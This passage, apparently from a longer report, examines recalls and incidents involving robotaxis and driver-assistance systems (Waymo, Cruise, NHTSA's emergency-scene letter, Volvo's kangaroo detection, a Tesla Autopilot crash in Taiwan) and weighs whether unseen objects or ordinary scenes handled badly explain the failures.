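The recalls are therefore weak evidence about whether unseen objects cause incidents. The filings don't rule out unseen objects as a cause, since a company could describe a failure to recognise an object as a failure to predict its movement. But they also don't support the idea that missing object classes are the main problem in today's robotaxi fleets, because a longer class list would not obviously have prevented any of the incidents as the companies describe them.

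### Rare events and ordinary emergencies

Companies tend to describe these failures as rare. Cruise wrote of "rare circumstances" and a "singular incident". Waymo called the chance of meeting a pickup towed like the one in Phoenix "exceptionally low" and attributed the closed-lane incidents in November to "unusual circumstances".

In announcing its 8 July letter to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. They had also failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

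Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called this a "functional insufficiency", a term that ISO 21448 also uses. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

Both sides could be right about the cases they have in mind. A pickup towed backwards at an angle is surely uncommon, while the fires and police operations in NHTSA's letter happen in every large city. Waymo's cars also drive over four million miles a week, so an event that a single car would meet once in 10 million miles happens somewhere in the fleet about every two and a half weeks, and a long tail contains many such events.

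Neither Waymo nor the regulator has published figures showing how common these scenes are. Waymo's filings give no rate per mile. CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* reports that the regulator's letter didn't name any companies or identify specific incidents. But whatever the rate, 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days are hard to dismiss as freak events.

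The disagreement also affects which remedy makes sense. If a scene is rare, a company may lack training examples, and generated ones could help. Roadworks and emergency vehicles are common enough for a large fleet to record many of them. If cars still handle them badly, a shortage of recordings is a less convincing explanation, and the fault may lie in how the company selects training examples or in what the planner does after the car recognises the scene.

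### Kangaroos and an overturned truck

Two older reports are more relevant to the problem of unfamiliar objects, but they are weaker evidence. Both concern cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis, and neither includes a technical investigation.

In 2017, Volvo said that its animal detection system had trouble with kangaroos. Its engineers had designed the system in Sweden with moose and other large animals in mind. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* repeats Volvo's interview with Australia's ABC News. David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, said that a kangaroo looked further away in mid-air and then closer when it landed.

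This would happen if the software judged distance by where an animal's feet appeared in the picture. A camera at height *H* sees a point on flat ground at an angle θ below the horizon, which puts that point at a distance of *H*/tan θ. If the animal is really at distance *d* but its feet are a height *b* above the ground, the same calculation gives

$$\text{apparent distance} = \frac{H\,d}{H-b}$$

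A kangaroo 30 metres away and half a metre off the ground would appear to be 45 metres away to a camera mounted 1.5 metres up. Volvo didn't confirm that its system worked this way. The system it was developing combined a camera with radar, which can measure distance directly.

Of the cases in these reports, Volvo's trouble with kangaroos comes closest to an unseen kind of object confusing a real system. It also suggests that collecting examples may not quickly solve the problem. Volvo's team had filmed kangaroos in 2015 and, after 18 months of study, still had no reliable way to detect them. But the report doesn't give detection rates or describe the training data, so readers can't tell whether the engineers needed more examples or a better method of measuring distance.

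The other report, Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), describes a Tesla that hit an overturned delivery truck on a Taiwanese motorway on 1 June 2020. The car drove into the truck's cargo area nine minutes after the truck had tipped over. The driver told police that he had set Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to 110 km/h and expected it to stop for obstacles. He braked when he realised that it wouldn't, but too late. Neither driver was seriously hurt.

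Police had not established the cause when Taiwan News published its report. One Tesla owner guessed that the sensors couldn't detect the truck's odd shape, and others blamed its white paint or the sun. A car expert thought that the car braked automatically only for moving vehicles and just warned the driver about stationary ones.

One weakness of the odd-shape theory is that the Tesla also didn't slow down for the truck's driver, who was standing on the road ahead of the wreck and had to jump out of the way. A standing person is a familiar object, so the truck's unusual pose can't be the whole explanation unless the system failed for two separate reasons. Even if the pose did matter, the crash would be an example of covariate shift rather than of an unseen object.

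None of these recalls or incidents involves a newly released vehicle model that a driving system failed to recognise. The closest example is still the simulated Cybertruck in tests by Chen and colleagues. A new model usually has wheels, lights and a windscreen like those of older vehicles, so a classifier may well give it a suitable label.
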